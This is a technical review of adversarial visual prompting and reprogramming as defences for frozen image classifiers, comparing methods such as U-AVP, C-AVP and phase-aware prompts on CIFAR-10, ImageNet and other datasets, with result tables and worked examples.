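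The attacker can also cancel the prompt if none of its values is larger in magnitude than a, where a is smaller than ε. This leaves a budget of ε − a for attacking the original image. If we ignore clipping and assume the attacker finds the best perturbation, robust accuracy with the prompt at budget ε can't be higher than robust accuracy without it at budget ε − a. For example, ordinary CLIP averaged only 3.6% under attack at ε = 1/255 across the 11 datasets, so no prompt with values of up to 3/255 could raise that average above 3.6% at ε = 4/255.

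A useful prompt for an ordinary classifier probably has to be nearly as strong as the attack, or stronger, on at least some pixels. The defender is free to use a prompt that strong, but it makes every image look less like the network's training images, which may partly explain why U-AVP loses so much clean accuracy.

It may seem odd that a fixed defence struggles when fixed attacks can work well. Researchers have found single perturbations, called universal adversarial perturbations, that make a network misclassify a large share of all images. Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Why Adversarial Reprogramming Works, When It Fails*, point out that finding one is essentially the same mathematical problem as finding a reprogramming pattern, because both average a loss over many images. But the requirements for an attack and a defence are different:

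- A universal attack needs one η such that, for most images x, f(x + η) is wrong.
- A universal defence needs one δ such that, for most images x and for every η within the budget, f(x + δ + η) is right.

A fixed pattern most easily shifts every image in the same way, which is much more useful for attack than for defence. A universal attack can succeed by pushing every image towards the same class, and it doesn't have to keep working after an opponent adapts to it. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so putting every image in one class makes 90% of the answers wrong. A prompt that did this would have 10% robust accuracy, no better than random guessing.

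### When reprogramming works

Research on reprogramming offers a way to put numbers on how much a single pattern can do. Zheng and colleagues approximate the loss as a linear function of the prompt. Let g_i be the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels of image i, and let g be the average of these gradients over all images. If the prompt's values may go up to a in either direction, the best choice is to set each one to a or −a, with the opposite sign to the matching entry of g. The average loss then falls by

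a · ‖g‖₁,

where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of g.

How large ‖g‖₁ is depends on whether different images need similar changes. If one image needs a pixel to be brighter and another needs it to be darker, their gradients cancel at that pixel. Zheng and colleagues measure this with the ratio

r = ‖g‖₁ / average of ‖g_i‖₁,

which is 1 if no gradients cancel and 0 if they all do. For two images with gradients (1, 1) and (1, −1), the average gradient is (1, 0), and r = 1/2.

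They tested this idea on 14 reprogramming tasks with learned frames. The networks were AlexNet, EfficientNet and a small convolutional network called CWNet. These are four of the results:

| Network and original training | New task | Accuracy (%) | r before training the frame (%) | r afterwards (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet, ImageNet | Chinese digits | 98.1 | 18.4 | 21.1 |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 46.0 | 13.6 | 11.3 |
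| CWNet, Chinese digits | Arabic digits | 19.1 | 92.8 | 4.8 |
| EfficientNet, random weights | Arabic digits | 11.8 | 4.0 | 3.4 |

Similarity between the tasks didn't help. A network trained on one set of handwritten digits failed on another, while networks trained on photographs of objects did very well on digits. Across the 14 tasks, the correlation between accuracy and r was 0.98 after training but not significant before. Larger frames also helped, but less. When the frame's side grew from 64 to 224 pixels, AlexNet's accuracy on Arabic digits rose from 76.5% to 90.1%.

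Englert and Lazić find the correlation after training unsurprising and don't see how anyone could use it to predict whether reprogramming will succeed. This seems right, since r is only informative once the frame exists, and by then it's easier to measure the accuracy.

The linear approximation allows a rough comparison between the prompt and an attack, though Zheng and colleagues don't make one. An attack on image i raises its loss by ε · ‖g_i‖₁. A prompt over the same pixels lowers the average loss by a · r times the average of ‖g_i‖₁, so a · r must be at least ε to offset the attack on average. The prompt must therefore be five times as strong as the attack if r = 0.2 (40/255 against 8/255), and ten times as strong if r = 0.1. These figures are only illustrative, because the values of r come from frames and unattacked images, and a linear approximation is poor for such large changes.

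Since r can't exceed 1, ‖g‖₁ can't exceed the average of ‖g_i‖₁. Within the approximation, perturbations made for each image therefore have at least as much effect on average as the best universal pattern of the same size, so a network that is easy to reprogram with a small pattern is also easy to attack.

Lowering the average loss doesn't by itself make the network robust. Zheng and colleagues measured accuracy on unattacked images, and their theory doesn't cover the size of the individual gradients once the prompt is in place.

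### Random networks and what training does to them

Englert and Lazić prove that reprogramming can work even on an untrained network with random weights. Their networks have one hidden layer of ReLU units, and the task is to tell apart two opposite corners of a high-dimensional cube after random noise has flipped many of the coordinates. They call a hidden unit "helpful" if it tends to push the score towards the right answer, and "unhelpful" otherwise. Their prompt leaves the biases of the helpful units at zero and gives each unhelpful unit a large negative bias, which mostly turns it off. As the number of inputs grows, the expected accuracy approaches 100%, provided the size and difficulty of the task stay within certain limits.

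This control over units was impossible in the two-unit example, where one unit's weights were the exact opposite of the other's. It is possible here because Englert and Lazić assume that the hidden layer has no more units than there are inputs. With random weights, the units' weight vectors are then independent of one another, so some prompt exists for any set of biases. The assumption often fails for image classifiers, because the first layer often has many more units than the image has pixel values.

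They also prove that if such a network trains for long enough on certain very cleanly separated data, its accuracy on many new tasks falls towards 50%, which is no better than guessing, whatever the prompt. This happens because every hidden unit's weight vector ends up pointing in one of two directions or shrinks to zero relative to the others. By the bias argument, a prompt affects each unit only through its product with that unit's weights. With only two directions among the units, the prompt's effect depends on just two numbers, even if it has thousands of pixels.

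Earlier attempts to reprogram networks with random weights had mostly failed. Englert and Lazić tested six full-sized image networks with random weights. They first passed 50 random images through each network to set its normalisation layers sensibly. They then enlarged each handwritten digit and blended it with a learned pattern, giving the digit only about 4.6% of the weight. Accuracy was between 88.8% and 91.8% for five of the networks and 72.0% for the sixth.

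None of this implies robustness. In the theoretical task, the helpful units together approximately compute how closely an input matches one of the two corners. If each coordinate agrees with the correct corner 55% of the time, then with enough coordinates these small advantages add up to near-perfect accuracy. But the total advantage is only 10% of what a perfect match would give, so an attacker who can change every coordinate by a little over 10% of its size can usually reverse the answer. Englert and Lazić also cite others' proofs that random ReLU networks have small adversarial perturbations, which a single gradient step can find.

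Zhou and colleagues prove an upper limit on the error rate under attack after reprogramming. The limit is a sum of four terms, one of which is at least as large as the original classifier's error rate under attack on its original task. For an ordinary classifier, that rate is already close to 100%, the maximum possible. The theorem therefore holds whether a prompt gives an ordinary classifier excellent robustness or none.

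### Changing how the layers combine features

If a prompt fails because it can't reduce the network's sensitivity, a defender could keep the weights and change the calculation that uses them. *Robustness Reprogramming for Representation Learning* (Hou, Torkamani and colleagues, 2025) does this by changing how each layer adds up its inputs. Despite the name, the method has no prompt and no new task.

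An ordinary unit multiplies each of its D inputs by a weight and adds up the products, which is the same as taking D times their average. A few extreme products can change an average a lot. Hou and colleagues replace it with an estimate closer to the median:

1. Start from the ordinary average.
2. Give each product a weight of 1 divided by its distance from the current average.
3. Calculate a new, weighted average.
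4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a few times, then multiply the result by D.

Suppose a unit has five products, each equal to 1, and an attacker changes one of them to 6. The ordinary sum goes from 5 to 10. After one round of reweighting, the changed product has a quarter of the weight of the others, and the result is about 6.5.

This example makes the method look better than it is, because an attacker with a budget of ε per pixel usually changes every pixel slightly instead of changing one pixel a lot. If all of a unit's weights have the same absolute value, the worst attack moves every product by the same amount in the same direction, and the median moves as far as the average. Any protection in the first layer therefore has to come from differences between the weights' absolute values.

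In practice, using only the new calculation ruins accuracy, so Hou and colleagues mix it with the ordinary sum. A number λ for each layer sets the share of the ordinary sum. They tested this on handwritten digits with a three-layer network, using a one-step gradient attack:

| Version of the network | Clean (%) | ε = 0.05 (%) | ε = 0.1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.8 | 31.8 | 2.6 |
| λ = 0.7 in every layer, no further training | 89.7 | 73.7 | 43.5 |
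| Only the three λ values trained, on attacks of 0.15 | 90.6 | 82.3 | 66.8 |
| Ordinary layers, weights adversarially trained | 76.4 | 66.0 | 57.6 |

Training three numbers raised accuracy under a one-step attack at ε = 0.1 from 2.6% to 66.8% and barely lowered clean accuracy. This is good evidence that defences with frozen weights don't fail simply because they have too few values to train. However, a one-step attack is fairly weak, and the network and task are very small.

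The results on CIFAR-10 are much less striking. Hou and colleagues started with a ResNet-18 an eighth of the usual width, which had 67.89% clean accuracy and 41.46% robust accuracy under PGD at ε = 8/255. An ordinary classifier would score close to zero under this attack, so this one had presumably already had some adversarial training. Training only the λ values raised robust accuracy to 44.09% and clean accuracy to 69.08%. The gain was larger at ε = 16/255, where robust accuracy rose from 16.99% to 24.94%. Setting λ to 0.4 in every layer without training gave 10.03% clean and 10.02% robust accuracy, about what a classifier would score by giving every image the same label.

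Their best results came from training the weights as well, which means the classifier is no longer frozen. This raised robust accuracy on the narrow network to 50.89% at ε = 8/255. A full-width ResNet-18 trained this way scored 52.60% under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, compared with 42.14% for ordinary adversarial training. Even the version with frozen weights requires access to the network's internals and extra computation in each modified layer.

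## What do separate prompts for each class add?

After the universal prompt failed, Chen and colleagues trained a set of prompts, one for each class, which they call class-wise adversarial visual prompting (C-AVP). For CIFAR-10, this means ten 8-pixel borders, δ₁ to δ₁₀, with 23,040 learned values in total. The network is the same frozen ResNet-18.

The defender doesn't know the class of a new image, so there is no way to look up the matching prompt. C-AVP tries all of them:

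1. Add δ₁ to the image, run the network and keep only its score for class 1.
2. Do the same with every other prompt, each time keeping only the score for that prompt's own class.
3. Answer with the class that has the highest of these scores.

The predicted class is the i with the largest f_i(x + δ_i), where f_i is the network's score for class i. Ten passes through the network produce 100 scores, and the rule uses ten of them.

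If all ten prompts were identical, this rule would give the same answers as a single prompt. The best set of class-wise prompts therefore can't do worse than the best universal prompt, but finding a good set is difficult.

### Prompts that carry their own label

The simplest approach, which Chen and colleagues call C-AVP-v0, trains each prompt separately, using the U-AVP objective on images of its own class only. The cat prompt, for example, is trained only on images of cats, so a pattern that makes the network classify any image as a cat would get a nearly perfect score on them, with or without an attacker.

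Such patterns are useful if somebody already knows the class. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Unadversarial Examples*, trained one patch per class and pasted the matching patch onto each image. With a patch covering 5% of the picture, an ordinary ImageNet classifier became 31.7 percentage points more accurate on average across 15 kinds of image corruption. Their method is meant for people who control the objects a camera will see, such as a drone operator who can repaint a landing pad. They also remark that a designer who controlled every pixel could write the correct label into the image. The C-AVP defender doesn't know the correct label, and a cat prompt that writes "cat" into the image is harmful on a picture of a dog.

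A perturbation may determine a classifier's output almost regardless of the image it is added to. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, trained a universal perturbation to make an ImageNet classifier classify images as "sea lion". They compared the classifier's scores for a photograph, for the perturbation alone and for the two added together. The combined scores correlated strongly with those for the perturbation and hardly at all with those for the photograph, so the photograph acted like noise added to the perturbation.

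Chen and colleagues compare this to a backdoor. In a backdoor attack, someone tampers with a network's training so that it assigns any image containing a certain trigger pattern to a class the attacker chose. A separately trained prompt can act like a trigger for its own class, even though nobody has tampered with the ResNet-18.

An invented example with two classes shows how this breaks the selection rule. Without a prompt, the network gives a typical cat image a cat score of 3 and a dog score of 0, and a typical dog image the reverse. Suppose the cat prompt adds 5 to the cat score of any image, and the dog prompt adds 12 to the dog score.

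| Image | Scores with the cat prompt | Scores with the dog prompt | The rule compares | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | cat 8, dog 0 | cat 3, dog 12 | 8 with 12 | dog |
| Dog | cat 5, dog 3 | cat 0, dog 15 | 5 with 15 | dog |

Both prompts appear to work well in training, where the cat image with the cat prompt and the dog image with the dog prompt each have a cross-entropy loss below 0.001. But training never compares the 8 with the 12, so nothing keeps the two prompts similar in strength, and the classifier predicts the stronger prompt's class for every image. The defence therefore reduces the number of correct predictions from two to one.

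On CIFAR-10, C-AVP-v0 had 19.69% clean accuracy and 13.91% robust accuracy under PGD-10 at ε = 8/255. Both are lower than U-AVP's 27.75% and 16.9%, although C-AVP-v0 has ten times as many learned values. Using the U-AVP prompt for all ten classes would have done better, so the low accuracy must come from the training objective rather than a lack of capacity.

### Three extra losses

C-AVP keeps the v0 objective and adds three losses that link the prompts for different classes. Each has the form max{difference, −τ}, where the difference is the score that should be lower minus the score that should be higher. Once that second score leads by τ, the loss stays at −τ, so widening the gap doesn't reduce it further. Chen and colleagues set τ = 0.1. In the formulas below, x is a training image and y is its correct class.

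The first loss asks for correct selection. The true class, scored under its own prompt, should beat every other class scored under that class's prompt:

ℓ₁ = max{ max over k ≠ y of f_k(x + δ_k) − f_y(x + δ_y), −τ }.

This is the comparison that the rule makes at test time.

The second loss penalises a prompt for pulling other classes' images towards its own class. If prompt i goes on an image of a different class y, the network should still score y above i:

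ℓ₂ = max{ f_i(x + δ_i) − f_y(x + δ_i), −τ }.

The third loss says that an image's true class should get its highest score under the matching prompt:

ℓ₃ = max{ max over k ≠ y of f_y(x + δ_k) − f_y(x + δ_y), −τ }.

Training averages each loss over the images, and also averages ℓ₂ over the mismatched prompts. It then adds γ(ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + ℓ₃) to the v0 objective, with γ = 3.

For the two-class example, the losses are:

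| Loss | Cat image | Dog image |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ₁, correct selection | 12 − 8 = 4 | 5 − 15 = −10, so −0.1 |
| ℓ₂, no pull on other classes | 12 − 3 = 9 | 5 − 3 = 2 |
| ℓ₃, matching prompt is best | 3 − 8 = −5, so −0.1 | 3 − 15 = −12, so −0.1 |

The first loss penalises the mistake on the cat image. The second penalises both prompts for pulling the wrong image towards their own class, even though the cat prompt's pull caused no error. The third penalises neither prompt, because a prompt that pulls every image towards its own class also gives that class its highest score. If each prompt added only 1 to its own class's score, all three losses would reach −0.1 on both images. The rule would then compare 4 with 1 and classify both images correctly.

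In Chen and colleagues' formulas, all three losses use clean images. Attacked images appear only in the v0 part, where the attacker works against the true class's prompt. A real attacker could also try to raise a wrong class's score under that class's own prompt, and the training objective doesn't cover this.

### What C-AVP gained on CIFAR-10

Chen and colleagues tested most combinations of the three losses on the ResNet-18:

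| Losses added to the v0 objective | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust, PGD-10 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (C-AVP-v0) | 19.69 | 13.91 |
| ℓ₁ | 22.72 | 13.01 |
| ℓ₂ | 40.01 | 25.40 |
| ℓ₃ | 17.44 | 11.78 |
| ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ | 57.03 | 32.39 |
| ℓ₁ and ℓ₃ | 26.02 | 15.80 |
| All three (C-AVP) | 57.57 | 34.75 |

The second loss matters most, which fits the backdoor explanation. On its own, it doubles clean accuracy and nearly doubles robust accuracy. Correct selection adds another 17 points of clean accuracy, but only when used with the second loss. The third loss alone slightly worsens results, as expected if trigger-like prompts already satisfy it. Added to the other two, it raises robust accuracy by 2.4 points and clean accuracy by almost nothing. Chen and colleagues suggest leaving it out to save computation.

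The abstract of the paper by Chen and colleagues reports that C-AVP has 2.1 times the clean accuracy of U-AVP and twice its robust accuracy. Both figures are right, but U-AVP is a very low baseline. C-AVP's clean accuracy is 37 percentage points below that of the same network without a prompt, with 4,243 mistakes on the 10,000 test images instead of 508. Under PGD-100, C-AVP raises the number of images classified correctly from none to 3,363.

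Whether that is a good trade depends on how often attacks happen. If a share q of all images comes from an attacker, the undefended network classifies 94.92(1 − q)% of them correctly, and C-AVP classifies (57.57(1 − q) + 33.63q)% correctly. C-AVP therefore gives more correct answers overall only if q is above 0.53. For U-AVP, the threshold is 0.80. A defender might still accept the trade at a lower q if mistakes under attack did much more harm than ordinary ones.

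Class-wise prompts don't seem to make correct answers harder to overturn. Under PGD-20, C-AVP keeps 60% of its correct answers and U-AVP keeps 61%, so robust accuracy doubled because clean accuracy doubled. C-AVP's main effect is to recover some of the clean accuracy lost with a universal prompt. That is useful, but C-AVP still loses more clean accuracy than it recovers.

### Ten copies of one network

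A prompt acts as a change to the first layer's biases, so C-AVP in effect runs ten copies of one network that differ only in those biases, b + Wδ_i. It takes one score from each copy.

On a linear classifier, separate prompts for each class add nothing to what a universal prompt can do. They change only the ten class biases, that of class i by w_i · δ_i, where w_i is the class's weight vector and δ_i is its prompt. A single prompt δ changes the same biases by w_1 · δ up to w_10 · δ, so producing any ten changes means solving ten equations with 2,304 unknowns. This is possible as long as the classes' weight vectors on the border pixels are linearly independent and the solution fits within the valid pixel range. With either kind of prompt, the attacker can still shift the scores as far as without one.

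Any advantage of separate prompts must therefore come from the nonlinear layers. Different biases can turn different units on and off in those layers, so each copy of the network can specialise. The cat copy must give cats a high score and everything else a low one, but it doesn't need to distinguish dogs from frogs. A universal prompt has to preserve all those distinctions in one network, which is probably why C-AVP loses so much less clean accuracy.

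Specialising has a drawback, because each class's score now comes from a different copy of the network. In a single network, an attack perturbation that raises the cat and dog scores by 3 each leaves the cat's lead unchanged. If the same perturbation raises the cat score by 1 in the cat copy and the dog score by 3 in the dog copy, the cat's lead shrinks by 2, so an attacker can look for perturbations that affect the copies unequally. Of the three extra losses, only ℓ₁ compares different classes' scores across copies, and it does so on clean images.

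Xu and colleagues' later retest, described below, suggests that choosing among the copies accounts for most of C-AVP's lost clean accuracy. C-AVP's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 52.17% when they tried every prompt and 92.67% when they used only the prompt for the class the bare network predicted. The bare network classifies about 95% of clean images correctly, so nearly all of them got the prompt for their true class. If both tests used the same prompts, that prompt rarely causes a clean image to be misclassified, and the extra errors in the first test come from the other nine.

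### The cost of trying every prompt

C-AVP runs the network once for each class, so every CIFAR-10 image needs ten passes. Yet Chen and colleagues report an inference time only 1.4 times that of the network alone. They don't explain the difference, but the likely reason is that a graphics processor can handle ten prompted copies of an image at once. A small network working on 32-pixel images leaves much of the processor idle, so the extra copies add little time. The ten copies still require ten times the arithmetic, so on a server whose processor is already fully used, the slowdown would probably be much closer to tenfold.

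With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, each image would need 1,000 forward passes, too many for spare capacity to absorb. The first loss compares all the prompts on every training image, so each epoch over ImageNet's 1.3 million images would take about 1.3 billion forward passes, not counting the attacks. If each prompt were a 30-pixel border on a 224-pixel image, the full set would contain about 70 million learned values, more than many of the networks it might protect.

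Huang, Dong and colleagues (2023) tested C-AVP at this scale as a comparison for their own method in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Masked Autoencoders via Test-time Frequency-domain Prompting*. They used a vision transformer trained first to reconstruct hidden parts of images and then to classify ImageNet. The attack budget on ImageNet was ε = 1/255, an eighth of the CIFAR-10 budget. They also tested two smaller datasets at ε = 4/255, one with 47 kinds of texture and one with 200 bird species.

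| Dataset | Clean, no prompt (%) | Clean, C-AVP (%) | PGD, no prompt (%) | PGD, C-AVP (%) | AutoAttack, C-AVP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textures, 47 classes | 72.4 | 46.0 | 39.4 | 55.1 | 25.4 |
| Birds, 200 classes | 81.8 | 43.5 | 17.8 | 39.1 | 12.7 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 83.6 | 50.2 | 1.9 | 31.3 | out of memory |

The loss of clean accuracy is between 26 and 38 points, much as on CIFAR-10, and doesn't grow steadily with the number of classes. The PGD results are less trustworthy. On textures, C-AVP was more accurate under attack than without one, which can't happen with an effective attack. AutoAttack roughly halved the accuracy measured with PGD on textures and cut it to a third on birds. The PGD figure of 31.3% on ImageNet is therefore probably too high as well, but AutoAttack ran out of memory there.

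### Choosing a prompt before using it

Later methods avoid the N passes by picking one prompt first. Huang and colleagues train one prompt for each group of similar images instead of each class. They form 1,000 groups by clustering the training images on the network's internal features. For a new image, they extract its features, find the nearest group centre and use that group's prompt. They then add the network's scores for the image with and without the prompt. This takes about three passes, however many prompts there are.

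When a group contains several classes, its prompt has to help the network distinguish them and can't succeed just by forcing one answer. This helps less when the groups closely match the classes, since the prompt for a group made up only of cats could still succeed by forcing the answer "cat".

Huang and colleagues learn these prompts in the frequency domain. A Fourier transform F rewrites an image as a sum of waves, from broad changes in brightness to fine detail. They add a learned pattern p to the medium and high frequencies, which a mask m selects, and transform the result back to pixels. Because the inverse transform is linear,

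F⁻¹(F(x) + m ⊙ p) = x + F⁻¹(m ⊙ p).

Each prompt can contain only medium and fine detail, but it is still a fixed pixel pattern added to the image, so the bias argument applies to it in full.

On ImageNet, a single universal prompt of this kind gave 78.3% clean accuracy and 3.8% under AutoAttack. The 1,000 separate prompts did clearly better, with 82.7% and 15.9%, and their clean accuracy was less than a point below the bare network's. But 15.9% is low for a budget of only 1/255, and more prompts didn't always help, since 1,500 groups gave 9.2%. The same defence had 69.3% accuracy under PGD, but this dropped to 53.8% when Huang and colleagues replaced the choice of prompt with a version that lets gradients through.

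Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) returned to one set of prompts per class in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Phase and Amplitude-aware Prompting*, published at ICML as *Phase and Amplitude-aware Prompting for Enhancing Adversarial Robustness*. They criticise C-AVP for the time it spends trying every prompt. Their method first runs the network without a prompt, then uses the prompts for the class it predicts, so it needs two passes regardless of the number of classes.

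Each class has two prompts. The amplitude prompt changes the strength of each wave that makes up an image, and the phase prompt shifts the wave's position. Earlier work had linked amplitude mainly to texture and phase to the structure of objects. During training, the method adjusts the weight of the amplitude prompts according to how well they work compared with the phase prompts. For both ordinary classifiers in the paper, that weight ended at 0, leaving only the phase prompts.

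A phase prompt isn't an additive pattern, and the bias argument doesn't cover it. Shifting every wave by a fixed amount is a linear operation on the image, so it has the form Px for some matrix P. The first layer then computes

W(Px) + b = (WP)x + b,

which is the same as changing its weights. This gives the defender a kind of control that no pixel border has, though P can only move waves around and can't remove any of them.

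If an attack has fooled the bare network, selecting by predicted label will choose the wrong prompt. Xu and colleagues therefore add a loss much like ℓ₂, which trains the prompts so that the frozen network can still classify an attacked image correctly with another class's prompt. Without this loss, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 10.01%, about the same as giving every image the same label. This result is a little puzzling, since most clean images should get the matching prompt. It would make more sense under C-AVP's rule, where one overly strong prompt could be selected for every image.

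The following results are for an ordinary ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with AutoAttack at ε = 8/255:

| Defence | How it chooses a prompt | Clean (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 94.83 | 0.00 |
| C-AVP | tries all ten | 52.17 | 32.26 |
| C-AVP | predicted label | 92.67 | 0.61 |
| Phase and amplitude | tries all ten | 86.59 | 38.33 |
| Phase and amplitude | predicted label | 87.12 | 37.34 |
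| Phase and amplitude, universal | no choice needed | 87.54 | 31.81 |
| Blurring the image, no prompt | – | 70.57 | 25.92 |

C-AVP gives almost no protection when the network's predicted label determines which prompt to use, because each prompt tends to reproduce the prediction the network made without one. Its protection depends on trying every prompt, so that step can't be skipped to save computation.

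The phase prompts do much better, but having one per class explains little of the improvement. Each image's prompt is chosen by the bare network's predicted label, which is wrong for every attacked image here, so the 37.34% comes entirely from prompts meant for other classes. A universal pair of prompts gives 31.81%, so the class-wise version adds 5.5 points.

Even these figures assume an attacker who doesn't know about the prompts, because Xu and colleagues aimed the attacks at the bare network. The last row shows how easily almost any change to the image can disrupt such an attack. In a separate test, they retrained the defences against attackers who know the prompts, then evaluated them against such attacks. The phase and amplitude method had 90.44% clean accuracy, with 27.95% robust accuracy after 20 attack steps and 17.64% after 40. C-AVP's robust accuracy was 0.01% in both cases, though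 it was probably tested with the predicted-label rule instead of its own.

Robust accuracy fell by more than a third when the attacker doubled the number of steps, so it would probably fall further with more. If it stayed at 17.64% under stronger attacks, the phase prompts would offer a much better trade-off than C-AVP, improving overall accuracy once more than about 20% of images were attacks. The number of classes matters too. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the method reached only 5.33% under AutoAttack, even though the attacker didn't know the prompts, and clean accuracy fell from 66.62% to 57.30%.

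## Can an ordinary classifier be made robust on a new task?

A prompt that adapts a frozen classifier to a new task must make it useful on unfamiliar images and keep its answers stable under attack. Zhou and colleagues tested this with classifiers trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The ordinary ones were a ResNet-18, a ResNet-50 and XCiT-S12, a small vision transformer. These three correctly label 69.75% to 82.00% of clean ImageNet images, but 0% under a PGD-20 attack at ε = 4/255.

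The main new tasks were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and GTSRB traffic signs. Training used PGD-10 and testing used PGD-20, usually with an attack budget of 4/255, half of what Chen and colleagues used against U-AVP. Each run lasted 60 epochs, and the reported figures are averages over three runs.

### Two ways to train against the attacker

The attack comes before the defender enlarges or frames the image, so the scores for the new classes are

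s(x + η) = W f( g(x + η) + M ⊙ δ ) + b.

With a learned linear layer, training adjusts δ, W and b together to minimise

the average of [ maximum over |η| ≤ ε of L(s(x + η), y) ].

U-AVP's objective also had a term for clean images, but this one trains on attacked images only.

Zhou and colleagues also tried a variant based on TRADES, the adversarial training method that Zhang, Xing and colleagues proposed in 2019. It minimises the average of

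L(s(x), y) + λ · [ maximum over |η| ≤ ε of KL( p(x) ‖ p(x + η) ) ],

where p(x) is the list of class probabilities that the scores produce. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P_i log(P_i / Q_i), which is zero when the two lists are the same and grows as they move apart. The first term rewards correct answers on clean images. The second penalises any change in the answer under attack, whether or not the answer was right. Zhou and colleagues set λ = 6, so stability counts heavily.

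Neither objective rules out a useless classifier. For example, if a network gives the correct class in a two-class task a probability of 0.9 and an attack lowers it to 0.5, the clean loss is 0.11 and the divergence is 0.37. The TRADES total is then 0.11 + 6 × 0.37, or about 2.3. A network that answers 50–50 for every image has a lower total of 0.69, because its clean loss is 0.69 and its divergence is zero, even though it can't tell the classes apart.

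### Letting the pattern depend on the image

Zhou and colleagues tested the frame and the whole-image pattern, which are the same for every image. They also tested a pattern whose strength varies with the image.

The varying pattern comes from Cai, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-specific Masks for Visual Reprogramming-based Prompting*. They noticed that a shared pattern can raise the training loss on some images while lowering the average, and that different images suit different pattern sizes. In their example with three cat breeds, the network was most confident about the Abyssinian with a pattern over the whole picture, but about the Bengal with a narrow border. So they kept one shared δ and trained a small network m to decide how strongly to apply it at each place:

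g(x) + m(g(x)) ⊙ δ.

For a ResNet, the mask network m has five convolutional layers and 26,499 learned values, about 18% as many as the shared pattern δ. It takes in the enlarged image and produces a 28 by 28 grid with separate values for red, green and blue. Each value applies to a block of 8 by 8 pixels. On 11 datasets with an ordinary ResNet-18, adding the mask raised average clean accuracy from 46.85% with the shared pattern alone to 52.53%. Using the mask network's output as the pattern, without δ, gave 42.59%.

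This could matter for robustness because a prompt that changes with the image is no longer a fixed change to the first layer's biases. In principle, m could learn to counteract part of an attack. But the attacker's perturbation also passes through m, so the attacker can manipulate m's output too. Zhou and colleagues report results for these masks only on a robust ResNet-18, so it's unknown whether the masks help an ordinary classifier.

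### Good results on small images

The strongest combination for an ordinary classifier was a pattern over the whole enlarged image with a learned linear layer. These are the results for XCiT-S12:

| New task | Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | clean images | 93.84 | 12.09 |
| CIFAR-10 | attacked images | 74.48 | 44.39 |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 73.84 | 48.02 |
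| CIFAR-100 | clean images | 77.28 | 0.78 |
| CIFAR-100 | attacked images | 52.91 | 24.55 |
| CIFAR-100 | TRADES | 52.63 | 27.24 |
| GTSRB | clean images | 88.70 | 1.74 |
| GTSRB | attacked images | 87.89 | 42.66 |
| GTSRB | TRADES | 84.35 | 53.66 |

These gains are larger than a classifier could get by always giving the same answer. On GTSRB, adversarial training raised robust accuracy by 41 points and lowered clean accuracy by less than one, so it would improve overall accuracy even if only 2% of images were attacks. On CIFAR-10 the break-even share is 37%, because the clean loss is much larger. Traffic signs may be easier to protect because they are designed to be simple and distinct, though nobody has tested that explanation here.

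The choice of network matters a lot. With the same pattern and output layer, the ordinary ResNet-18 reached 24.17% robust and 44.10% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, and 37.16% and 76.92% on GTSRB. TRADES lowered its robust accuracy on all three tasks, for example from 24.17% to 11.54% on CIFAR-10, although it had helped XCiT-S12 every time.

The budget matters too. When Zhou and colleagues trained and tested the ResNet-18 at ε = 8/255, it got 32.54% clean and 18.35% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, close to U-AVP's 27.75% and 16.81% at the same budget. The closeness may be partly luck, because the experiments differ in many ways, including the network's original training and the size of the prompt. Still, it suggests that XCiT-S12's much better numbers are due in good part to the weaker attack and the different network. There are no XCiT-S12 results at 8/255 to check this.

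It's also unclear how much of the gain comes from the prompt, because Zhou and colleagues didn't train the linear layer against attacks without a prompt. That comparison matters because Li and colleagues found that, on clean images, a better way of reading the outputs could beat long prompt training. The figures for ordinary classifiers all come from PGD, and Zhou and colleagues ran AutoAttack only on robust classifiers.

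### Poor results on larger images

The results in the appendix are very different. Zhou and colleagues repeated the experiment on four datasets of larger images, resized to 128 by 128 pixels before the attack. The network, pattern, output layer and budget were the same as in the previous table. The last column gives the share of images that would have to be attacked before the adversarially trained version gave more correct answers overall.

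| New task | Classes | Clean accuracy, clean training (%) | Clean accuracy, adversarial training (%) | Robust accuracy, adversarial training (%) | Break-even share of attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers102 | 102 | 65.58 | 26.85 | 0.04 | 99.9 |
| OxfordPets | 37 | 87.63 | 35.97 | 4.00 | 93 |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 397 | 59.31 | 20.02 | 6.71 | 86 |
| Food101 | 101 | 64.69 | 12.30 | 5.82 | 90 |

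With clean training, robust accuracy was at most 0.23% on these datasets. Adversarial training raised it in every case, and Zhou and colleagues present the results as further support for their approach. That interpretation is hard to accept for an ordinary XCiT-S12. On Flowers102, its robust accuracy after adversarial training was 0.04%, or two or three of the 6,149 images they describe as the test set, and its clean accuracy fell by more than half.

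A second transformer, ViT-S+ConvStem, did somewhat better. After adversarial training, its ordinary version had 3.11% robust accuracy on Flowers102 and between 11% and 13% on the other three datasets. Clean accuracy was also higher, at 32% to 54%. The drop from small to large images is therefore not unique to XCiT-S12, though its size probably depends on the network.

### Why might larger images be harder?

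The number of classes explains little of the difference in robust accuracy between datasets. OxfordPets has 37 classes and GTSRB has 43, and clean training gives nearly the same accuracy on both, 87.63% and 88.70%. After adversarial training, however, robust accuracy is 4.00% on OxfordPets and 42.66% on GTSRB. SUN397 has by far the most classes and the highest robust accuracy of the four larger datasets.

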